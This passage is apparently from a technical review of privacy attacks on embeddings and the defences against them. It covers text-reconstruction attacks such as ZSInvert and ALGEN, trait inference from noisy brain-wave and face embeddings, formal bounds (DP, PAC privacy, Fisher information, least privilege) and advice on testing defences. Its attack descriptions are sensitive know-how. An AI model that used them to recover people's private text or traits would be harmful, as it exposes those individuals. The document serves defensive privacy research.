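| GTE | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| GTE-Qwen | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Contriever | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Noise at σ = 0.01 barely weakened the ZSInvert attack. Noise at σ = 0.1 did weaken it, but also made search with GTR fail completely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ZSInvert works on noisy embeddings as long as they remain usable for search.

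If embeddings have a length of 1, noise at σ = 0.01 shifts the similarity between the target and any candidate by only about 0.01. The scores of similar candidates shift by nearly the same amount, so their ranking rarely changes. For two candidates whose embeddings are 0.2 apart, the gap between their scores changes by about 0.002.

ZSInvert recovered much less text when Wang and colleagues ran it through their noisy encoder, with a word overlap of 0.15 and a BLEU of 0.01 on GTR. This is probably partly because each candidate received fresh noise, which shifts the gap between two candidates' scores by about 0.014 instead of 0.002. Choosing the best of 900 candidates then favours those whose noise happened to raise their scores. The difference between 0.54 and 0.15 is large enough that other changes in the set-up may also have contributed.

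ZSInvert's texts in that test still had embeddings similar to the originals', with an average cosine similarity of 0.86 for GTR and 0.96 for GTE (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction). Wang and colleagues interpret this as a match in meaning without a match in words. But ZSInvert searches for texts with high similarity scores, so these scores are weak evidence that someone reading the output would learn what the original was about.

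*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares published reconstruction attacks and finds that all need either the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) shows that the leaked set can be small. The attacker trains a text generator for their own encoder, then uses up to 1,000 leaked pairs to calculate a matrix that converts the victim's embeddings into that encoder's format.

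The usual noise also barely weakened this attack. Chen, Xu and Bjerva measured success with ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. For GTR embeddings of short sentences, the attack scored 0.37 without noise and 0.34 at σ = 0.01, while random embeddings scored 0.12. At σ = 0.05 the attack's score fell to 0.22, but the embeddings also became less useful. When classifiers used them to judge how two sentences were logically related, accuracy fell from 60.5% to 46.5%.

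### From meaning to a trait

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, ZSInvert recovered the meaning of a text but not its wording. The original, a web passage about stomach-reduction surgery, said that patients could lose a lot of weight with one operation and not need a second. The reconstruction made the same claim. Recovering that much of a medical note would be enough to reveal its subject.

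They also tested ZSInvert on emails from the energy company Enron, without noise and without the correction model. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original email, and 82% to 92% were classified as leaks, depending on the encoder. With GTE-Qwen, the figure was 92% even though word overlap was only 0.22. However, "any information" is a low bar, because a reconstruction that revealed only that an email offered congratulations would count as a leak.

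Recovering the subject of a note can also mislead an attacker. If a note says that Anna has never smoked, a rough reconstruction might keep the subject of smoking but lose the word "never". Some traits depend on a single word, while others, such as a long-term illness, affect the whole text. High scores for meaning therefore suggest that many traits are at risk, but they don't measure how accurately an attacker could infer any of them.

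Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran the simpler, direct test of training a classifier to infer a trait from noisy embeddings.

### Sleep and waking in brain-wave embeddings

Tai tested this directly on embeddings of brain-wave recordings. The attacker tried to tell whether a person was asleep or awake, using sleep recordings from 13 people. For each of five random splits, the attacker trained a simple classifier on eight people and tested it on the other five, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising individuals.

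Both attackers trained the same classifier. One ignored σ, while the other first used it to calculate the Wiener gain, which shrinks the entries most affected by noise. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sleep and waking. Guessing scores 50%.

| σ | Attacker who ignores σ | Attacker who uses σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% | n/a |
| 0.5 | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| 1.0 | 88.1% | 88.7% |
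| 2.0 | 79.9% | 81.7% |

At σ = 2.0, the better-informed attacker's advantage over guessing was 0.63, down from 0.81 without noise. Noise that large would swamp a text embedding of length 1, so the entries in these embeddings must be much larger, and the σ values are not comparable with those for text. The largest gain from using σ was only about as large as the typical variation between splits.

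Tai also tried to identify which of five stages of sleep or waking a recording came from. Balanced accuracy was 50.9% without noise and 49.2% at σ = 1.0, compared with 20% for guessing.

Noise did more to hide people's identities. Tai used another encoder to match recordings to 20 known people. The match was right about 92% of the time without noise and 26% of the time at σ = 2.0. Tai also tested how well an attacker could predict the strength of different brain-wave frequencies. The correlation between predicted and true values, beyond what meaningless embeddings achieved, fell from 0.84 to 0.35. The two scales differ, so the falls are hard to compare exactly, but a designer who tested only re-identification at σ = 2.0 might have missed substantial leakage of other information.

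Another of Tai's tests provides weaker evidence about defences than it appears to. Tai trained the sleep classifier with DP and found that its balanced accuracy stayed at 91% for ε = 4 and ε = 8, then fell to 64% at ε = 1. Tai concludes that DP training failed to remove the attribute while keeping the classifier useful, but no defence could have done both, because the useful task and the hidden attribute were both sleep versus waking. DP training also protects the people whose data trained the classifier, whereas the attack targets the person whose embedding the classifier receives.

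### Gender in protected face embeddings

Face recognition systems compare embeddings to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Several research groups have tried to alter the embeddings so that they still identify people but no longer reveal gender. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) tested two of these schemes, neither of which adds noise. PFRNet trains a network to separate gender from identity, and PE-MIU cuts the embedding into blocks and shuffles them at random.

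The attacker needs a fairly small collection of face photographs labelled by gender and access to the protection software, but doesn't need to know how the software works. They run the photographs through the software and compare the resulting embeddings with the target's protected embedding. They then guess the target's gender from the labels of the most similar faces, for example by majority vote among the top 11.

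The attack works because face recognition systems tend to give two different people a higher similarity score if they are the same gender. A protection scheme that keeps recognition accurate has to preserve most similarity scores, so it usually preserves this pattern too.

The attack predicted gender with up to about 90% accuracy. Averaged over several combinations of databases, its best settings reached 89% against PE-MIU and 80% against PFRNet. Standard classifiers trained on PE-MIU's protected embeddings had reached only 50% to 71%, which made the scheme look much safer than it was. Against PFRNet, a standard classifier sometimes did better than the attack, reaching 86% in one combination of databases where the attack reached 73%.

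They survey a defence that does use noise, Cosine-Sensitive Noise, but do not attack it. They cite its developers as reporting that it reduced the accuracy of gender guesses from about 90% to about 65%, while recognition errors rose only from 0.09% to 0.18%. The developers tested it with a classifier, and PE-MIU had also passed that kind of test.

The argument about similarity also applies to noisy text embeddings, although Osorio-Roig and colleagues did not test them. At σ = 0.01, a search engine still finds nearly the same documents for a query. An attacker with labelled notes could search them using Anna's noisy embedding and count how many of the closest notes describe smokers. If similar notes tend to come from patients with similar habits, noise that preserves search will also preserve much of this evidence.

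In *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection*, a later study of PE-MIU, Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the faces themselves. They gave shuffled embeddings to a network trained to turn unprotected embeddings into pictures, and counted a reconstruction as successful if a face recognition system accepted it as the original person.

Osorio-Roig and colleagues report success rates of up to about 98%, but only when the scheme shuffled very few blocks, such as two out of eight. When it shuffled all the blocks at random for each person, success ranged from 0.08% to 39%, depending on block size and the strictness of the recognition system. Gender guesses from the reconstructed faces were right 49% to 64% of the time, compared with 81% to 89% for unprotected embeddings. The attacker did not know the random shuffle and had not trained on shuffled embeddings.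 The researchers expect that an attacker who knew the random seed could undo the shuffling and succeed almost every time.

A defence can prevent reconstruction and still reveal the trait it was designed to hide. Guessing gender from reconstructed faces did little better than chance in many settings, while comparing protected embeddings directly identified it correctly nearly 90% of the time. The two face studies used different recognition systems, so their numbers are only roughly comparable.

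### Knowing the noise and the strength of the noise

How much an attacker gained from knowing about the noise depended on what they wanted to recover. The table shows how much of each attack's success remained after the designer added noise. For sleep and waking, success means the advantage over guessing.

| What the attacker recovered | Noise | Share kept, ignoring the noise or its scale | Share kept, allowing for it |
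|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording (BLEU, GTR) | σ = 0.01 | 22% | 78% |
| Words in any order (GTR) | σ = 0.01 | 58% | 89% |
| Sleep or waking | σ = 2.0 | 73% | 78% |

Noise most easily obscures the fine details of an embedding, and exact wording depends on those details, so an attacker trying to recover it has to handle the noise well. Sleep and waking differ in broader ways that are harder for noise to obscure. Tai's comparison probably understates the benefit of knowing about the noise, because even the attacker who ignored σ trained on noisy examples.

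Knowledge of the noise played no part in the success of ZSInvert or ALGEN at σ = 0.01. The noise was simply too weak.

The type of noise may matter less than the amount. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) found that Laplace noise resisted text reconstruction better than Gaussian noise at every ε it tested. But different mechanisms can add very different amounts of noise for the same ε, so Laplace noise may have done better only because more of it was added.

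Other defences have not yet been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. *TextCrafter* (2025), for instance, trains a network to choose how to change each embedding, and assumes that the attacker has no access to that network. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), a study of commercial encoders, measures only what attackers can recover from unprotected embeddings.

Noise did protect embeddings in some tests. In the film-review experiment by Du and colleagues, an attacker trained on noisy embeddings could not identify a film's genre. ALGEN also failed against embeddings protected by metric DP, at every ε from 1 to 12. Its ROUGE-L scores were between 0.11 and 0.13, about the same as for random embeddings, which suggests that the attack recovered nothing. Chen, Xu and Bjerva nevertheless describe these scores as a privacy risk, because they were more than a quarter of the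 scores without noise.

That failure is weak evidence of safety. Chen, Xu and Bjerva report that at ε = 12, classifiers for the intended tasks were almost as accurate as without noise. The embeddings therefore still contained plenty of information about the text. The classifiers were trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples or more, while the attacker had at most 1,000 leaked pairs. An attacker with as many examples as the classifiers had, labelled by smoking status, might identify smokers as accurately as the classifiers did their tasks.

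## What would withstand an adversary who knows the whole system?

To withstand an adversary who knows the whole system, a defence needs a proven limit on the success of every possible attack. A list of failed attacks is not enough, because an attack that fails with 1,000 leaked examples might succeed with 10,000. The proof has to assume that the attacker knows the encoder, the type and scale of the noise, and how traits relate to embeddings across the population. Only the random numbers drawn for Anna may stay secret. The limit must also cover everything the clinic ever releases about her, because several releases together can reveal a trait that no single release reveals.

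Differential privacy (DP) meets this requirement. But a strong guarantee for a single embedding of length 1 requires noise of about σ = 9.7 per entry, which makes the embedding useless for search. Researchers have therefore looked for narrower guarantees that still hold against every attacker but need less noise.

### Limits on reconstruction

*Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo et al., 2023) gives a limit on how accurately any attacker can reconstruct an encoder's input, even one who knows everything about the encoder except the random draw. The limit depends on Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the input alters the probabilities of different outputs. The larger it is, the more accurate the reconstruction can be.

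For an encoder with Gaussian noise, the Fisher information is the matrix

J(x)ᵀJ(x)/σ²,

where J(x) contains the rates at which each entry of the embedding changes with each entry of the input x. Let F be the average of this matrix's diagonal entries over all inputs, and let P be a similar average for what the attacker knew beforehand. The mean squared error of any reconstruction, per entry, is then at least

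1/(F + P).

Suppose the input is a single number, which the encoder multiplies by 3 before adding noise with σ = 0.6. F is then 3²/0.6² = 25. An attacker with no prior knowledge has a mean squared error of at least 0.04, or a typical error of at least 0.2. If the attacker knows that inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, P is also 25, so the limit falls to 0.02, or a typical error of 0.14.

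The proof requires a smooth encoder, but designers can usually make an encoder smooth by replacing a few components of the network. The proof also requires inputs that vary smoothly, so it does not apply directly to text, which consists of discrete words. For most real data, P has to be estimated from samples. Maeng and colleagues acknowledge that too low an estimate makes the claimed limit wrong.

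They also acknowledge that a poor reconstruction can still reveal a trait. If a record has 100 equally variable entries and one of them is smoking status, an attacker who learns that entry exactly and nothing else reduces the average error by only 1%.

Many practical encoders add no noise, and for these the limit is zero even if the encoder discards most of its input. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, August 2026) addressed this by treating each direction in the input separately. Suppose an encoder carries 100 units of information about one direction and 1 about another, and the attacker has no prior knowledge. The older formula inverts the average, 50.5, and gives a limit of 0.02. The new one averages the limits for the two directions, 0.01 and 1, and gives 0.505.

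Without noise, the new limit is

(1/d) Tr((UᵀSU)⁻¹),

where d is the number of entries in the input, U contains the directions that the encoder ignores for practically every input, S is the matrix of the attacker's prior information, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. An attacker can do no better in an ignored direction than prior knowledge allows. For example, if a record consists of two unrelated numbers, each following a bell curve with variance 4, and the encoder outputs only the first, the average squared error is at least 2. If the encoder responds to every direction for at least some inputs, the limit is still zero.

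Hwang and colleagues extend their limits to measures of similarity that better reflect what people notice in an image. But none of these limits prevents attribute inference, because an encoder that discards everything except smoking status would score very well and still reveal whether someone smokes.

### Limits on average information

PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy limits an attacker's success at any kind of inference. It uses mutual information, I, which measures how much a release reduces uncertainty about a secret on average. I is zero if the release is independent of the secret, and 0.69 nats (natural units of information) if the release fully reveals a yes-or-no trait that had even odds.

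Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, give the limit as

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I,

where p₀ is the success rate of the best guess without the release and p is the attacker's success rate with it. A simpler and slightly looser version follows:

p − p₀ ≤ √(I/2).

With I = 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 0.1, so an attacker who would have been right 50% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time. At the clinic, where calling everyone a non-smoker is already 80% accurate, the full formula gives a maximum of 88%.

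Unlike DP, this guarantee assumes a known probability distribution for the data, and it holds only on average. If Anna was equally likely to smoke or not, a release that revealed her smoking status 2.9% of the time and was blank otherwise would also have I = 0.02 nats.

To set the noise, the designer runs the system on many possible datasets and measures how much the output varies. For an output that is a single number with variance v, Gaussian noise with variance v/(2I) is enough. At I = 0.02 nats, the noise has five times the standard deviation of the output. Little noise is needed if the output hardly depends on the secret.

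A trained model's predictions often change little when its training data changes. Zhu and colleagues used this to protect the training data of an image classifier. Each answer leaked at most 2⁻³² nats, and the classifier was still 87.79% accurate on a standard collection of small photographs. After a million answers, an attacker trying to tell whether a particular picture was in the training data could be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

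That total required a new proof because, even if each answer leaks little by itself, an attacker can choose the next question to exploit what earlier answers revealed. Zhu and colleagues have the system track what an ideal attacker would believe after each answer and recalculate the noise accordingly, and they prove that the total leak is then just the sum of the individual leaks.

Anna's own embedding is a much harder case, because it is supposed to change with her note. If embeddings of length 1 vary equally in every direction, PAC privacy needs noise of σ = 5 per entry at I = 0.02 nats. Under DP, the same noise limits any attacker who starts with even odds to 58% accuracy in the worst case, so PAC privacy does not reduce the noise needed here.

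The designer also has to choose the right secret. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) applied the method to a language model. They trained 128 versions on overlapping subsets of the private records and kept secret which version was the real one. The system chooses each token by a vote among the versions and adds noise only where they disagree. If each token leaks at most b, a text of T tokens leaks at most bT.

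They then forced some versions to memorise a test phrase. At one setting, an attacker could not tell whether the real version had memorised the phrase, but the system still printed it about as often as before. A model protected in this way would stop readers from learning whether Anna's record was in the training data, but it could still reveal that she smokes.

### Noise trained to hide one trait

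A designer who cares only about smoking can treat smoking status as the secret instead of the whole note. Zheng and Li (2022), in *InfoCensor*, train an encoder on this principle. For each input, the encoder outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve, and the released embedding is a random draw from it. Training minimises

task error + λI(z; s) + κI(ŷ; s),

where z is the embedding, s is the hidden trait, ŷ is the final prediction, and λ and κ set the importance of hiding the trait.

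If the trait has two equally likely values, Zheng and Li prove that no attacker's accuracy can exceed

½(1 + √(1 − (1 − I/ln 2)²)),

where I is the information about the trait in the embedding. At 0.02 nats, this is 62%, close to the PAC limit.

The method was tested against attackers who could run the encoder and had half of each dataset, with the hidden trait labelled. The table shows the result of the better of two attacks.

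| Task | Hidden trait | Attack, ordinary encoder | Attack, InfoCensor | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, InfoCensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, from a face | Gender | 82.6% | 61.4% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Age, from a face | Race | 68.4% | 49.2% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Illness, from health records | Age | 30.0% | 21.0% | 83.1% | 82.0% |
| Author's age, from a tweet | Identity | 47.1% | 26.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
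| Author's age, from a tweet | Gender | 74.2% | 68.4% | 87.6% | 85.2% |

InfoCensor hid most of these traits much better than earlier censoring methods, with little loss in task performance. The gender of a tweet's author was still fairly easy to guess.

The proof covers every attacker, but only if the designer knows the true value of I. Zheng and Li estimate it during training from small batches of examples, and a low estimate could be wrong. Their limit also covers only a single draw, so releasing the same note repeatedly would weaken it.

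The direction of the estimate's error matters too. *Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release* (Alsulaimawi and Liu, 2026) trains a similar encoder using a lower bound on I, calculated from the success of a simulated attacker. If that attacker is weak, the bound can be near zero while the embedding still contains a lot of information about the trait. In the paper's tests, newly trained classifiers did little better than guessing. This is encouraging but doesn't guarantee protection, and the paper explicitly excludes attackers who query the encoder adaptively.

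### The limit on hiding everything else

These methods need a list of traits to hide. The least-privilege principle is more ambitious and requires an embedding to reveal only what its task needs. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) that, under common conditions, no useful embedding can achieve this.

They measure usefulness by how much the embedding improves predictions of the task's label over always guessing the most common label. They measure leakage about another attribute by how much better an attacker can infer it from the embedding and the true label than from the label alone. This excludes what the label itself reveals, which nobody can hide from a recipient entitled to the label.

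They proved that if an embedding multiplies accuracy on its task by some factor, it multiplies the attacker's accuracy on some attribute by at least as much. For example, an embedding that raises accuracy on an evenly balanced yes-or-no task from 50% to 75% multiplies the attacker's accuracy on some attribute by at least 1.5. This is true of every encoder, with or without noise, however it was trained.

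The proof assumes that inputs, labels and attributes each have finitely many possible values, and that every label is possible for every input. The second assumption is reasonable when labels are uncertain, as when people disagree about whether a face is smiling. Under this assumption, knowing the label never rules out any input, so an informative embedding always reveals something beyond the label. The theorem does not apply if the input determines the label. The clinic could then release the label itself, which reveals nothing more.

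The attribute that leaks may not interest anyone. Suppose an encoder outputs only "smiling" or "not smiling", each half the time, and the recorded label disagrees with it for one photograph in 1,000. Define an attribute that is 0 if the two disagree and otherwise a random number from 1 to 999. Someone who knows only the label guesses this attribute correctly one time in 1,000. Someone who also sees the embedding can tell when the two disagree, and guesses correctly two times in 1,000. The embedding doubles the attacker's success, which satisfies the theorem, but it reveals nothing that matters.

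But ordinary attributes leaked as well when Stadler and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces, using each of 12 attributes in turn as the task. In every case, the embedding helped an attacker guess at least one other attribute more than it helped with the task. For example, a network trained to recognise smiling helped an attacker guess whether the person was white. When they retrained each network to censor the attribute that leaked most, another took its place.

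They also prove that any embedding that satisfies local DP satisfies the least-privilege principle to the same degree. Where the theorem's conditions hold, least privilege cannot offer similar protection with less loss of usefulness, although some researchers had hoped it would.

### What naming the trait makes possible

Under the theorem, a designer can still hide smoking in particular, but the loss of accuracy depends on how closely smoking is related to the task. Suppose the clinic wants embeddings that reveal lung disease but not smoking, and that 50% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the disease. If the embeddings reveal nothing about smoking, any program that relies on them must diagnose the same share of smokers as of non-smokers. Its error rates in the two groups must therefore add up to at least 40 percentage points. If the disease were equally common in both groups, hiding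 smoking would not force any errors.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove a general form of this trade-off. They also prove that any attacker must be wrong at least

H/(2 log₂(6/H))

of the time, where H is the uncertainty about the trait, in bits, that remains after seeing the embedding. This limit is loose. If the embedding reveals nothing about an evenly split trait, H is 1 and every attacker is wrong half the time, but the formula guarantees an error rate of only 19%. Zhao and colleagues also calculate H from the best attacker they could train. A stronger attacker would have less uncertainty, so the true guarantee could be lower still.

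In experiments on census records and faces, encoders trained against a simulated attacker hid a specified trait with less harm to task performance than local differential privacy noise caused. The noise either obscured both the trait and the information needed for the task or left both easy to infer.

A designer can combine the two methods by removing most of the trait from the embedding before adding noise. Suppose smoking shifts an embedding by a total distance of 0.04. With noise at σ = 0.01, an attacker who knows the shift is right 98% of the time, assuming that embeddings vary in no other way. If training removes nine-tenths of the shift, the attacker's accuracy falls to 58% with the same noise. Noise alone would have to be ten times as large (σ = 0.1) to have the same effect, and search fails completely at that level.

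To make this a guarantee, the designer would have to prove that the remaining shift is at most 0.004 for everyone. Training can only show that the shift was small for the examples and attackers tested. Feature DP avoids this problem only if the public part of the record does not reveal the trait.

### Replacing the sensitive part

A system can replace an embedding with someone else's instead of adding noise to it. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two approaches. The paper's system converts a recording into a transcript and an embedding of the speaker's voice, protects the embedding, and synthesises new speech from the transcript and the protected embedding.

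The first method uses the Laplace mechanism to add noise to the voice embedding, which has 2,048 entries. The system caps the embedding's length at 18.5, so two embeddings can be up to 37 apart. The noise has an average length of 2,048 × 37/ε, which is about 76,000 at ε = 1.

The second method picks a replacement from 527 public voices. It chooses voice j with probability proportional to

exp(εsⱼ/4),

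where sⱼ is the cosine similarity between that voice and the speaker's. This is an example of the exponential mechanism, which makes better-matching choices likelier but never certain. Changing the speaker can change a similarity by at most 2, and therefore a voice's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of all the weights can change by the same factor, so no voice's probability changes by more than e^ε.

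Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that the best setting for added noise was around ε = 2,600. With less noise, an attacker got better at matching recordings to speakers. More noise didn't help further, and they suspect that it made the synthesiser produce generic speech. A guarantee at that ε is worthless. Choosing a replacement voice kept the attacker's average performance at chance for every ε up to about 100.

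A guarantee at ε = 100 is not meaningful either, but replacement also works at ε = 1. The synthesiser always receives a real voice, so the speech stayed clear and natural at every setting. Even a voice chosen completely at random would work. Replacement works here because the recipients need the words, not the original voice. Replacing the embedding of Anna's note with a random stranger's would make it useless for search.

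Replacement also works well over repeated recordings. If the system chooses a voice for Anna once and reuses it, further recordings reveal nothing more about her real voice. But the guarantee does not cover the transcript, which the system leaves unchanged. If Anna mentions her nicotine patches, an adversary can still learn about them from her words.

### Keeping embeddings out of sight

Some tasks need a result computed from many embeddings and can be done without anyone seeing the embeddings themselves. Cryptography can hide the embeddings in these tasks without damaging them. In secure aggregation, each pair of people agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to their value and the other subtracts. Suppose Anna's value is 1, Ben's is 0, and they agree on 700. They keep only remainders after division by 1,000, so Anna sends 701 and Ben sends 300. Neither message reveals anything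 by itself, but they add up to 1,001, which leaves the correct total of 1.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted data, so that only the holder of the key can read the result. Multi-party computation splits each value into random-looking shares and gives them to several servers, which compute the result together. This protection fails if too many servers collude.

These methods hide the inputs, but the result can still reveal them. If the clinic's patients used secure aggregation to count smokers, an attacker who knew everyone else's status could subtract the other smokers from the count to learn Anna's. The result therefore needs DP noise, which the patients can add jointly. Each of the 940 patients could add noise with σ = 0.33 before masking their value, for a total of σ = 10. This error is much smaller than the 27 from flipping their answers. If half the patients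 colluded and subtracted their own noise, the rest would still provide σ = 7.

Capano and colleagues report that Apple combines secure aggregation with DP to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph. The main drawbacks are slower computation and less flexibility. In their tests, training a model entirely on encrypted data could take 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Having each participant train locally and encrypt only the updates was about ten times faster than that, but revealed the intermediate versions of the model. The participants also have to agree on the calculation in advance, so a researcher cannot explore the embeddings freely.

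A service can also withhold the embedding and release only a final answer, although the answer can leak information too. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and releases the most common answer. Statistical tests can then certify, with confidence 1 − α, that every input within a distance R of the original would have received the same answer. An attacker who sees the answer gains an advantage of at most α/2 in telling any two such inputs apart, but there is no guarantee beyond R. In one test, the defence widened the typical range of values that a hidden numerical trait could take, given the answer, only from 23.5 to 30.0.

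### How to test a defence

Proofs can contain mistakes, and many useful defences have no proof, so designers also need to test their defences. The test should give the attacker everything except the random draw. The attacker should run the defence on labelled examples and train several kinds of attack on the results.

*VoxGuard* (Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard voice anonymiser in this way. It rebuilds speech in a different voice, without any DP guarantee. The attacker had between 1 and 200 anonymised recordings of a known speaker and tried to tell whether a new recording came from the same person. Some attackers used an ordinary voice-recognition network, while others first retrained it on anonymised speech from a separate collection. The attackers then compared the new recording with either the average of the known ones or the closest match.

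The table shows each attacker's equal error rate, which is the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. The table also shows the share of true matches each attacker found when wrongly matching only 0.1% of non-matches.

| Attacker | Equal error rate, 30 recordings | True matches found, 30 recordings | Equal error rate, 200 recordings | True matches found, 200 recordings |
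|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained, average | 47.2% | 0.2% | 47.4% | 0.3% |
| Not retrained, closest match | 48.5% | 0.3% | 48.0% | 0.8% |
| Retrained, average | 36.3% | 1.2% | 36.5% | 1.2% |
| Retrained, closest match | 35.1% | 19.3% | 20.8% | 58.7% |

A designer who tested only the first attacker would have thought the anonymiser nearly perfect. With 30 recordings, the two retrained attackers had almost the same equal error rate, but one found 17 times as many true matches as the other. A test should therefore report the share of true cases the attacker finds at a very low false positive rate, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for membership inference.

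Measuring performance at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes a large sample. The clinic has only 752 non-smokers, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.13%. To base the estimate on ten false alarms, it would need about 10,000.

A test should also allow repeated releases, because going from 30 recordings to 200 tripled the number of true matches for the strongest attacker, though it did not help the one that used averages. Averaging works well against independent noise, but here it diluted the strong matches. The designer should therefore try several ways of combining releases, up to the largest number of releases the system would ever allow.

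Traits need to be tested separately. Tsaprazlis and colleagues did no better than chance when they tried to infer gender and accent by comparing embeddings for similarity, but a simple classifier trained on the same kind of embeddings recovered both traits almost perfectly. With protected face embeddings, classifiers had sometimes failed where comparing similarity succeeded. Either defence could therefore have passed a test that used only one of these methods.

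The designer should compare the attacker's success with the imputation baseline, calculated from the same labelled examples and background facts. A second baseline is the success of an attacker who sees only the task's label, as in Stadler and colleagues' work, because it measures how much the intended result reveals. Checks with meaningless embeddings, like those in Tai's study of brain-wave recordings, can show whether the test itself inflates the attacker's score.

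Finally, the designer should measure usefulness with the same encoder, noise scale and number of releases as in the attack. A defence can look both private and useful if the designer measures privacy with high noise and usefulness with low noise. The designer should also give honest users and the simulated attacker equally strong programs and equally large training sets.
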